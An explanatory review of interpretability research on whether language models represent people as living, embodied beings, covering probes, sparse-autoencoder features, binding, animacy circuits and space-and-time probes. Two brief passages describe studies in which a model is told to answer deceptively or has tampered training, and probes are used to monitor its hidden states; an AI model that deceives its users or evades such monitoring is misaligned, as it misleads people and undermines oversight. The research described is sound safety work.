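# Whether language models represent people as physical, living beings: the interpretability evidence

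## What would count as representing a person as a living body?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it, so almost everything it encodes about people comes from writing, such as biographies, news reports, medical notes, novels and chat logs. The people behind the writing are organisms with bodies, and each body occupies one place at a time, can be injured, lives for some decades and dies. Interpretability research, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, can measure how much of this a model's internal states encode.

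The question matters for AI safety because developers shape a model's apparent concern for humans largely through text. That concern might be for the written traces of people (names, profiles, messages in a chat window) and not for the people who left them. Someone who stops writing still has a body, so a model that tracked only the traces could keep the text in good order while the person came to harm. Good answers do not settle which of the two a model tracks, which is why researchers are interested in its internals. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of moves, but few people would say it had a model of the game.

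### From words to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and further computation transforms the result. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97 percent of a large set of place names and names of historical figures spanned more than one token in Pythia, a family of openly released models. The embedding of a final fragment such as "-stein" does not identify a person, so later layers have to combine information from the fragments to represent the person.

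A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to estimate a property from a model's activations. To build one for year of death, they collect the activations at the last token of several thousand historical names, fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the known years, and score the result on names they held back. The score is often R², the share of the variation that the probe explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If a weighted sum predicts the property well, the property has a linear representation, meaning that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. Here, the activations for people who died later lie further along that direction.

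Probes find only what researchers look for. Dictionary learning starts from the other end. Single neurons make a poor unit of analysis: in a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions called features:

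activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. The run that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Such a feature might activate wherever a text mentions someone bleeding, and researchers would name it by reading the passages that activate it.

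Two further methods change activations to test the effect on the output. Steering adds a direction to the activations. Researchers might add an "injured" direction while the model processes a character's name, then check whether the character goes to hospital in the story it writes. Patching copies activations from one input into another. Researchers might give a model a passage saying that Alice lives in the capital of France, overwrite the activation at "France" with one from a passage about Thailand, and check whether the model now places Alice in Bangkok.

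### Three tests

*Use and usability* (2026) describes a first and weakest level of representation, at which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not behaviour depends on that state. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, two of which are that the activations carry information about a property and that the system uses this information for its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists these two and a requirement that the activations be able to misrepresent the property, though *Representation in large language models* considers that requirement unnecessary in a diagnostic list.

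For people, the following three tests cover most of what is at stake.

1. The floor test: a probe reads the property from the activations better than a predictor can from surface cues, meaning features of the wording itself, such as a name's spelling or a passage's topic.
2. The use test: changing the representation changes the output in the way the property would lead one to expect.
3. The binding test: when a text mentions several people, the property attaches to the right one, along with that person's other properties.

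Binding, or linking attributes to the same person, is one of the criteria because a living body is a single organism. Given a passage about a 71-year-old woman in Lyon who has broken her hip, a model could encode "Lyon", "71" and "broken hip" as separate themes of the passage, and even use each of them, without linking them to any one person.

### Reading beyond the surface

Suppose a probe predicts when a person was born. The spelling of a first name already gives much of that away, since Ethels and Jaydens belong to different generations. A high score might then reflect the name and little else. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this by placing every probe score between two reference points. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts without the model's activations. The ceiling is the best that any predictor could do from the full input; no activation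 can exceed it, because the model has nothing else to work from. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes a share of it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, a probe for year of birth scores 0.70, a predictor given only the spelling of the first name scores 0.50, and the full passage would allow a score of 0.90. U is therefore 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, meaning the activations provide half of the possible improvement over spelling alone. If spelling alone reached 0.68, the same probe score would give U = 0.02 / 0.22, or about 0.09.

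Real scores, too, can look far apart but recover similar shares of the headroom. A biological model that Garg tested scored 0.81 and 0.57 on two sets of cell data. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the model recovered 57 and 52 percent of the headroom. U can also be negative. Othello-GPT is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty got 74 percent right, which is below the 80 percent floor from recording which player placed each disc and ignoring later flips. But a linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent and recovered 92 percent of the headroom. The network represented the board relative to the player about to move, so a failed floor test may mean only that the researchers tried the wrong description of the property.

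Probe scores are also uninformative when there is no headroom. If every injured person in a dataset is described as "wounded", a floor predictor can match the ceiling by detecting that word. If the passage never reveals whether Ann survived the crash, the ceiling is no higher than the floor. One remedy is to train a probe on one kind of wording and test it on another. Garg did this with probes for whether a statement is true. A floor predictor trained on number comparisons fell to chance, 0.49, on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes still reached 0.97.

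The floor depends on the cues used to set it. Garg's floors for language models come from short runs of letters or words, and a predictor with access to word meanings would set a higher floor. For most of those cases Garg could not estimate a ceiling and set it to 1, which can only make U smaller. With these floors and ceilings, the published probes for places around the world score above the floor, but those for a user's age or gender do not. The method also does not test whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

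### Readable and unused

Li and colleagues explain how a property can be readable from a model's activations even though the model doesn't use it. One part of an activation may hold the property while the later layers use only another part. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so some weighted sum of them will often track a fact about the world that the rest of the network ignores. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) therefore treats probes as a way to shortlist places where researchers might intervene.

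The features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer factual questions deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to rank features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features. The probe's direction was already known to affect behaviour, so the gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses is likely to be wider for untested probes.

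Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six sizes of Pythia through training. By step 1,000, a probe could read the target property almost perfectly in every size. But in 43 of 48 combinations of size and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction. This shows that a direction can be useful for reading a property without being useful for controlling it. Xun steered along only one direction at one site, the gentlest form of steering, so the models may still have used the information in other ways.

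In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models did fairly well on both readability and control, while Qwen3 14B was often readable but hard to control. This gap can also appear within a single wrong answer. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. A comparable failure involving people would be a model that encodes a user's broken ankle but still suggests a run.

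### Used for the wrong person

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short passages, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Their patching experiments indicate that the activation at each name or country is roughly a sum of two vectors. One carries the content ("Alice", "France"), and the other works like a tag, with Alice and France sharing one tag and Bob and Thailand sharing another. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country with the same tag.

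Feng and Steinhardt then swapped the tags on the countries without changing their content. Accuracy on the first person fell from 99 percent to zero, because the model gave her the other person's city. Swapping the tags on both names and countries brought accuracy back to 97 percent, and adding random vectors instead barely reduced it. When only the countries' tags are swapped, the countries still determine the output, so they pass the use test but completely fail the binding test.

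Binding can join several properties to one person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, gave a model passages about two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. They trained a probe for each kind of property on plain template sentences, then used the tags to work out which properties belonged to whom, such as that Greg was the nurse and Laura the physicist. The probes still worked when the passages were rewritten as stories or translated into Spanish. When hidden instructions, tampered training or gender bias distorted the model's answers, the probes matched the passage more closely than the answers did. Passing the binding test therefore does not guarantee use either, because a model can bind a property to the right person and still not rely on it when it answers.

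Some of this binding follows the order of the text. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". To find who loves pie, a model can retrieve "the second person mentioned". In lists of twenty, this positional method worked well near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour of the model they examined most closely, and other methods, which use the words themselves, took over. Because being second in a list is a fact about the sentence, correct binding within a short passage is a necessary but modest step towards representing a person.

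### When a representation counts as a world model

A world model is an internal representation of how things stand outside the text, which the model draws on to produce its output. Li and colleagues make this precise. Let w be the state of the world, say Ann's condition after a fall. A process α, people writing about her, turns w into text. The first part of the network, f, turns the text into activations, and a simple readout g, such as a linear probe, turns the activations into a short description: alive, in Oslo, left arm broken. The activations contain a world model if that description matches the simplification φ that an observer would make by looking at the world directly:

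φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

This alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model is learned if no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input. It is emergent if no such function can compute it from the output either. A network trained to label patients as injured would have to encode injury, so that encoding would not be emergent. The model is causal if the description predicts how some aspect of the output changes when researchers intervene. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network generated negative reviews when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive ones when it was fixed at one.

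The "learned" condition corresponds to the floor test and the "causal" condition to the use test. Binding needs no separate condition, because a description of several people that gives Ann's broken arm to Bob is already wrong. The standard is deliberately minimal. It requires a representation of the current state of things, not the ability to work out what a second fall would do to the arm. It also doesn't require one world model to cover everything. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems, each covering only some subjects, and they expect many networks to mix a world model with rules of thumb.

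### Surface cues or a world

Researchers can accept the same measurements but interpret them differently. On the surface-cue reading, a probe succeeds because people describe similar things in similar words. Stories of grief, for example, share a vocabulary even when none contains the word "grief". Barenholtz tested this reading with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged these vectors over a name or a sentence, which discards word order, and recovered much of what earlier studies had decoded from language models about places, years of death, pain and emotion.

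A model can form an orderly timeline from counts of how often words occur together, without any other information. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assumed that these counts depend only on the distance in time or space between the things the words name, and found that real text comes close to this. They proved that word vectors learned from such counts arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve, and that a linear probe can read dates and coordinates from the vectors.

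Those who favour the world-model reading accept the counts and ask why they have that shape. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the circle survived. The time of year affects many other words, and they proved that such robustness follows when a hidden variable governs the statistics. On this view, a model that captures the pattern across the whole vocabulary has largely recovered that variable. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) adds evidence from training on speech to children. It measured how much a token for something in the scene helped a model predict the matching spoken word. Early in training, the benefit followed how often the two occurred together, but later it grew in ways those counts did not explain. The "scene" also reached the model as tokens, so the result concerns links between kinds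 of text more than contact with the world.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The models beat the static vectors on several tests, sometimes by a wide margin, and the comparison with averaged word vectors does not address steering results. A case in which the wording barely changes but the state of the world changes a great deal would separate the two readings. "The climber fell half a metre" and "the climber fell forty metres" are nearly the same sentence, but they describe bodies in very different conditions. The number alone is a weak clue to injury, since forty could also be a count of minutes or grams.

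## Do models separate people and other living beings from things?

A forty-metre fall would probably injure a climber badly but would not hurt a boulder. To register that difference, a model first has to separate living beings from things, a distinction linguists and psychologists call animacy. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, define an entity as animate if it is alive, sentient or capable of intentional action. An ordinary person has all three properties, but an oak is alive without having intentions, and a ghost in a story can act intentionally though it is not alive, so a model could pass many animacy tests by tracking only one of the three.

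English seldom marks animacy explicitly. It shows mostly in which words go together. For example, the verb "complain" can take a person or a dog as its subject, but not a fork. Animacy in language also doesn't follow biology closely. One scale that linguists use ranks humans highest, followed by imaginary beings, then animals, then plants and bacteria, and finally inanimate things, so a fairy ranks above a dog and a living tree ranks near the bottom. Speakers may also treat a being as more animate when they feel close to it, so they may treat their own dog as more animate than a dog they don't know.

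In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on an artificial language, and its representations of animate and inanimate nouns fell into separate clusters. In 2017 Li Lucy and Jon Gauthier found that static word vectors learned from real text were an unreliable source of information about animacy. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, did better. In 2023 Carina Kauf and colleagues found that these models are sensitive to whether a verb calls for an animate noun.

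### A peanut in love

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, first tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families on ordinary nouns. They used pairs of sentences that differed by a word or two, such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". A model got a pair right if it gave the sensible sentence the higher probability. On 1,000 pairs where the animate noun was the subject of an active verb, the models scored over 80 percent, and some beat the human annotators. On 1,000 passive pairs like the one about Lisa, they scored about 80 percent and humans 86 percent.

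A model could do this well without representing anything as alive. If "blouses" rarely follows "kissed by the" in its training text, word associations are enough. Hanna and colleagues therefore distinguished the animacy of a type (peanuts in general) from the animacy of a token (the particular peanut in this story). Stories can pull the two apart, and psychologists had already tested people on stories of this kind. They had measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word fits its context badly. For the models, Hanna and colleagues used surprisal:

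surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave the word)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

In one set of 60 stories, a nurse talks to a patient who has been in a boating accident. The patient is a sailor in one version and an oar in the other. People's N400 was high at the first "oar", but by the third mention it was indistinguishable from their response to "sailor". The models' surprisal at "oar" also started high and dropped steeply, but at the third mention most models still showed a significant difference between the two words, and only the largest did not. The drop is weak evidence because transformers contain attention heads that copy earlier words, and copying alone makes a repeated "oar" less surprising.

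A second set of stories avoided the repetition. In one, a girl sits next to a diamond who likes to eat erasers and sing songs, and the story ends by calling the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". Without the story, "valuable" was more likely to follow "The diamond was quite". With it, every model on average gave "foolish" a higher probability, and the large models favored the animate adjective in over 90 percent of stories. In a third set, a peanut has a big smile on his face and is then amazed at winning the jackpot. When the character was a peanut, surprisal was slightly lower at the second cue than at the first, but it did not fall when he was a "fellow". Larger models came closer to treating the two characters alike, but a significant gap remained.

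A model could produce these results while ignoring the peanut and the diamond. Amazement and foolishness are common in stories about people, and the diamond's story also contains a girl, so a model that simply continued a story about people would also favour "foolish". Hanna and colleagues raised this worry themselves and noted that James Michaelov and colleagues had built a simple model that works in roughly this way. In terms of the three tests, the stories show that the models use some information, but not that they bind it to the right character.

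To test models with less context, Hanna and colleagues wrote 10,000 sentence openings with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after an opening about a human, such as "The woman began to". They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ more. In every model, adding "spoke" moved the predictions closer to the human ones. In the OPT models, and slightly in the LLaMA models, the predictions were then closer to those for a human than to those for an ordinary chair.

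Individual continuations varied widely. After "The kilt commented and started to", the top predictions included "walk" and "laugh", but for a telephone that sighed, the model predicted "ring". The noun therefore still affected the prediction, in this case by making it fit an ordinary telephone. The kilt predictions may depend only on the verb, since people who comment often laugh afterwards. Verbs for mental or social acts shifted the predictions more than verbs for physical acts. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this is because metaphors describe objects as dancing but seldom as marrying or volunteering.

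Chat models show similar behaviour. In *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024) asked GPT-4 and six other models to choose between sentences and to rate how surprising a story was on a scale from 0 to 30. GPT-4 matched or exceeded human accuracy on the active sentences, and the models rated objects that came alive as less surprising as the stories went on. Some of the sentence pairs also show that the standard test does not simply separate living things from non-living ones. "Galileo is concealed by the woman" is labelled acceptable and "Galileo is concealed by the horse" unacceptable, although the horse is as alive as the woman.

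### The animacy circuit

Behavioural tests don't show how a model arrives at its answer. To find out, Punzo and colleagues searched four open models for a circuit, a set of components and connections inside the network that produces a particular behaviour. The models were GPT-2 Small and three newer, larger ones from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In related work on GPT-2 Small, Yue Li, Yan Cong and Elaine Francis had identified attention heads through which animacy affects the choice between active and passive sentences.

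The prompts came in pairs that differed in one verb:

- "The victim was examined by the"
- "The victim was blinded by the"

The first calls for a person, such as a doctor, and the second for an inanimate cause, such as a flash. The researchers used another language model to generate the vocabulary and checked it by hand. They kept 9,532 pairs after filtering for plausibility and for words that are single tokens in all four models.

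Since many nouns could follow each prompt, Punzo and colleagues scored two whole lists, each with roughly 400 to 450 words. One held nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", and the other held nouns for objects, substances, events and other inanimate things. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The metric is the difference between the average logits of the two lists:

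lean = average logit of the person nouns − average logit of the inanimate nouns

A model passed a pair if its lean was positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". It would pass a quarter of the pairs by chance, and the four models passed between 45 and 50 percent. The criterion is strict, because a model that leans towards people after both verbs fails the pair even if "blinded" shifts its lean a long way in the right direction. Punzo and colleagues continued only with the pairs each model passed, so the circuits they found explain only the successes.

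To find a circuit, they estimated how much each connection, or edge, contributed to the difference between the two prompts, and ranked the edges. They then ran the model on the "blinded" prompt while patching in the signals from the "examined" prompt along the top-ranked edges only. Faithfulness measures how much of the difference this restores:

faithfulness = (patched lean − "blinded" lean) / ("examined" lean − "blinded" lean)

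In an invented example, the lean is +1.0 after "examined" and −1.0 after "blinded", and patching a set of edges raises the second figure to +0.7. Faithfulness is then 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85, the threshold Punzo and colleagues set. Qwen reached it with 1.74 percent of its edges, while the other three models needed 7 to 13 percent. Random sets of edges of the same size restored almost nothing. The circuits are larger and more spread out than those other researchers have found for tasks such as naming a country's capital.

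When the researchers replaced the signals on just the circuit's top 20 edges with those from the "blinded" prompt, faithfulness fell below 0.1 in every model, meaning the models responded to "examined" almost as if it were "blinded". The most damaging of the other 20-edge sets they tried still left faithfulness at 0.58. After removing the circuit, they searched again and found no backup. This is strong evidence that the models use the circuit for these prompts.

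Punzo and colleagues then tried three variants of the task. In the first, they took new prompts from the older benchmark, such as "Amanda was respected by some", and kept the two lists of nouns. In the second, they kept the prompts but replaced the nouns with the names of people and the names of places, organisations and products. In the third, they changed both the prompts and the nouns.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Circuit accuracy, new prompts | Circuit accuracy, new targets | Circuit accuracy, both new | Full model accuracy, both new |
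|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.01 | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.03 | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.06 | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.02 | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

With one exception, the circuits still worked after a single change, but they failed when both changes were made. The full models still got most of those prompts right, so other parts of the models must handle animacy there. The scores on new prompts are also easy to overrate. Every benchmark prompt calls for an animate noun, so a circuit with a fixed preference between the targets would score near 100 percent or near zero regardless of the prompt. That may partly explain why GPT-2's circuit scored 95 percent with one set of targets and 5 percent with the other.

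### A circuit for who did it

The models get the contrast from the verb. Punzo and colleagues found that verbs like "examined" and verbs like "blinded" already formed separate groups in the activations that enter the first layer, before the network has processed the sentence. Later layers turn this difference into a preference for one list of nouns, so the circuit passes the use test. But the prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, and a list of verbs could tell them apart, so this experiment could not show that the circuit goes beyond surface cues.

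The circuit also concerns the noun that comes next, not the subject of the sentence. "The victim was blinded by the" has a living person as its subject, but it is the inanimate prompt of the pair because the next noun is probably a thing. Some of the clearest contrasts had a robe, a tree or a house as the subject, as in "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the".

The animate list, too, contained only nouns for people. Punzo and colleagues chose these to contrast plausible intentional agents with inanimate causes, and they state that the study does not cover biological life more broadly. A dog, a virus or a falling tree could also injure the victim, but none was on the animate list. The study isolates human agency, meaning whether the sentence is about to name a person who did something.

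### Dictionary features for people

Dictionary learning does not need a list of target words, so it could find a representation of living beings that no one had thought to test for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best-known early use of the method on a large model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic split the activations in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features. Some features responded to particular famous people, and others to people's states of mind.

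Templeton and colleagues gave a model the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and switched off its active features one at a time to see why it continued with "sad" and not "happy". Of the two features that mattered most, one responds to people who want time to themselves and the other to sadness and grief. The sadness feature was active at "John feels", although no earlier word in the prompt mentions sadness. Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had inferred John's likely mood. The same result would be expected if people who ask to be left alone are usually sad in written stories, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

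"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary of features covered only about 60 percent of them, and rare concepts tended to be missing. The paper also says there was no rigorous way to check whether features capture the model's actual computation. If a dictionary contains no feature for living things, the model may still represent them through a combination of other features.

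Neuronpedia, a public website, lists features of smaller open models with descriptions written by another language model. One feature in GPT-2 Small seems to track the word "human" and what usually comes after it. The first of its two descriptions, "text related to human attributes or physical characteristics", sounds like a feature for bodies. But the tokens that the feature makes more likely support the second, "references to 'human' in various contexts". They include "beings", "oids", "readable" and "itarian", which complete "human beings", "humanoids", "human-readable" and "humanitarian".

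Other entries are similarly ambiguous. Neuronpedia describes one feature both as references to specific people and as occurrences of the word "person", and the feature promotes "who" and "whom". Another, in an early layer of GPT-2 Small, is labeled "names or pronouns referring to people" and is active on about 2.3 percent of tokens. There are also entries for being alive, including one in the second layer of Gemma-2-2B labeled "references to the concept of being alive". Another is labeled "words and phrases indicating something is alive or living", but the tokens it promotes, such as "and" and "rofoam", have no obvious link to life. Both labels concern statements that something is alive, whereas a feature for living things would also have to respond to a gardener or a sparrow when the text doesn't mention that they are alive.

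Brain scans provide independent evidence that some features track people. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used high-resolution brain scans of eight people listening to 200 varied sentences. The scans measured activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Lepori and colleagues ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and used its dictionary features to predict how strongly each voxel responded.

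The researchers were most interested in voxels that responded reliably to language but whose responses were not explained by the two main known factors, how hard a sentence is to process and how abstract it is. Of 160 such voxels, 32 formed a group that the same ten features predicted. The features responded to emotions and relationships, people taking part in events, and possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their". The researchers then kept these features fixed and searched 1,490 other voxels across the left hemisphere. Five of the eight participants had more than three voxels that fitted the pattern. In those five, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80 percent) lay in the left temporoparietal junction, a region that other studies link to thinking about what other people think and want. Of the voxels that the features predicted well but in a different pattern, only 23 percent lay there.

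The search had no information about anatomy, so the concentration in one region is striking. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo (2026) found a broader match of the same kind in two other models, with five categories of meaning corresponding to different brain regions. But Lepori and colleagues did not test whether the region handled thoughts about other minds in their participants, and three of the eight did not clearly show the pattern. Pronouns and emotional words may also account for part of the match. The region's usual role suggests that the match between the features and the brain concerns people as social agents more than as bodies.

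### When labels mislead

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far feature labels can be trusted. They repeated Templeton and colleagues' basic demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, and these worked at first. A coffee feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A feature for regret, mourning and sadness also matched its label, and turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sorrowful one.

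Other features did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so the feature did affect the output, but it represented a string of letters rather than coffee. A feature for exposure to hazards responded just as readily to a photographer's exposure settings, and one for climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens. Steering the model by boosting features was also unreliable. A slight boost to a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only with a stronger boost.

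The same problem could affect every feature for people or life. Researchers usually label a feature from the passages that activate it most, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that such a label may describe when the feature is active rather than what it causes. The two Neuronpedia labels about being alive are of this kind, and the tokens the second feature promotes give no reason to think it makes the model write about living things. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a dictionary can behave well without its features being reproducible, so a "people" feature in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another.

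In the method's defense, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a newer way of training, called Matryoshka, finds more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the company's earlier dictionaries. It arranges features from general to specific. Lepori and colleagues used a Matryoshka dictionary, while Ronge and colleagues used an older type. Lepori and colleagues also argue that doubts about whether features affect a model's output do not apply to their study, because they needed features only to predict brain responses. That is fair, but it also means their result cannot show that the model uses its features for people.

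A third reply is to work with groups of features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues grouped features that become active together and found that removing or strengthening a whole group changed the output in predictable ways. The groups stood for concepts such as countries and capital cities. A similar experiment on groups of features that stand for people would be more convincing than any single label, particularly if it included people whom the text never calls "human" or "person".

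### Alive, or an agent in the text?

Most of this evidence fits a model that encodes which entities a text treats as agents. Models treat the peanut as animate because the story gives him a smile and a jackpot, and verbs for mental and social acts shift predictions more than verbs for physical acts. The circuit distinguishes people performing actions from events. The features that predict activity in the group of voxels around the left temporoparietal junction concern relationships, emotions and people in events.

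Treating the peanut as an agent is correct, because he is one in the story. But a model that follows the text this closely might also treat people as things when a text describes them that way, for example in a report on "units" that a camp "processed". Hanna and colleagues used only stories that describe things as people, so they did not test this case.

Life and agency need separate tests, and it is easy to write cases that have only one of them. A company sues, decides and apologises, but it has no body. A patient who has been in a coma for a month is alive but does none of these things. Researchers could train a probe on clear cases, such as runners and boulders, and then apply it to companies and comatose patients, with the wording matched as closely as possible. If the probe detects life, it should group the patients with the runners, and if it detects agency, it should group the companies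 with the runners. Steering the model along the probe's direction would then show whether the model relies on that direction, for instance when it predicts who needs water or who can die.

The answer matters most for people who depend heavily on others to survive, such as newborns and unconscious patients. They are as alive as anyone else, but sentences about them mostly describe what others do to them, so a model that encoded only agency would represent them most weakly.

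## Do models represent where and when things are in the real world?

Every living person is in a particular place at a particular time, even a patient in a coma. To represent someone as a living body, a model would need some representation of places and dates. In the best-known search for one, researchers tried to read a map of the world and a timeline of history directly from a model's activations.

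### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) worked mainly with Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They compiled six datasets. Three pair places with their coordinates, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three pair historical figures with the year they died; songs, films and books with their release dates; and New York Times headlines with their publication dates.

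The list of people contains 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, including Cleopatra, Dante Alighieri, Blanche of Castile and Carl Sagan. For each decade, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the 350 most famous people who died in it. They gave the model each name with no other text and trained a linear probe to predict year of death from the activations at the last token. On held-out names, R² was 0.785 for the smallest model and 0.835 for the largest, so the probes explained about four-fifths of the variation in year of death.

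The probes used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (true year − predicted year)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

An activation in Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, so a probe has thousands of weights and could fit chance patterns in the training names. The second term discourages this by penalising large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe for places predicts latitude and longitude in the same way.

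| Dataset | Names | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
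| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The model names give the number of parameters in billions, and larger models scored higher on every list. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, could have found a more complicated encoding but scored hardly better than the weighted sum, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a prompt such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the scores.

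### A map built from country labels

A probe can produce a good map even if the model has none. Suppose the model only has a separate feature for each country, which is active when a place is in that country. A probe could then compute

latitude ≈ 64 × (in Norway) − 9 × (in Peru) + …

with one term per country. It would put every Norwegian town in the middle of Norway and still score well, because most of the variation in latitude is between countries. The model would have a list of countries, and the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates in its training data. A timeline could come about in the same way from features for centuries.

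Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by training probes on data that left out a whole country or century. They measured the results with a proximity error. If a person died in 1500 and the probe predicts 1600, the error is the share of all figures whose predicted years fall between 1400 and 1600. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

For the 70B model, leaving a place's country out of the probe's training data raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a US place's state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188. For historical figures, leaving out the century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Probes trained on one kind of entity, such as cities, also worked on others, such as natural landmarks.

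The probes usually put a country missing from their training data in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned its own layout, which the probe must convert into latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of features could give the same result. With Norway missing, for example, a feature for Scandinavia would still place Oslo near Stockholm.

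Leaving out a single century is also an easy test, because the centuries on either side remain. Barenholtz left out much larger blocks in a test of Llama-2-7B. Leaving out each continent in turn made the probe's predictions worse than guessing the average location (R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude). Leaving out each fifth of the historical figures in turn lowered R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.19. When the figures who died after 1814 were left out, half of the predictions for them were off by more than 337 years.

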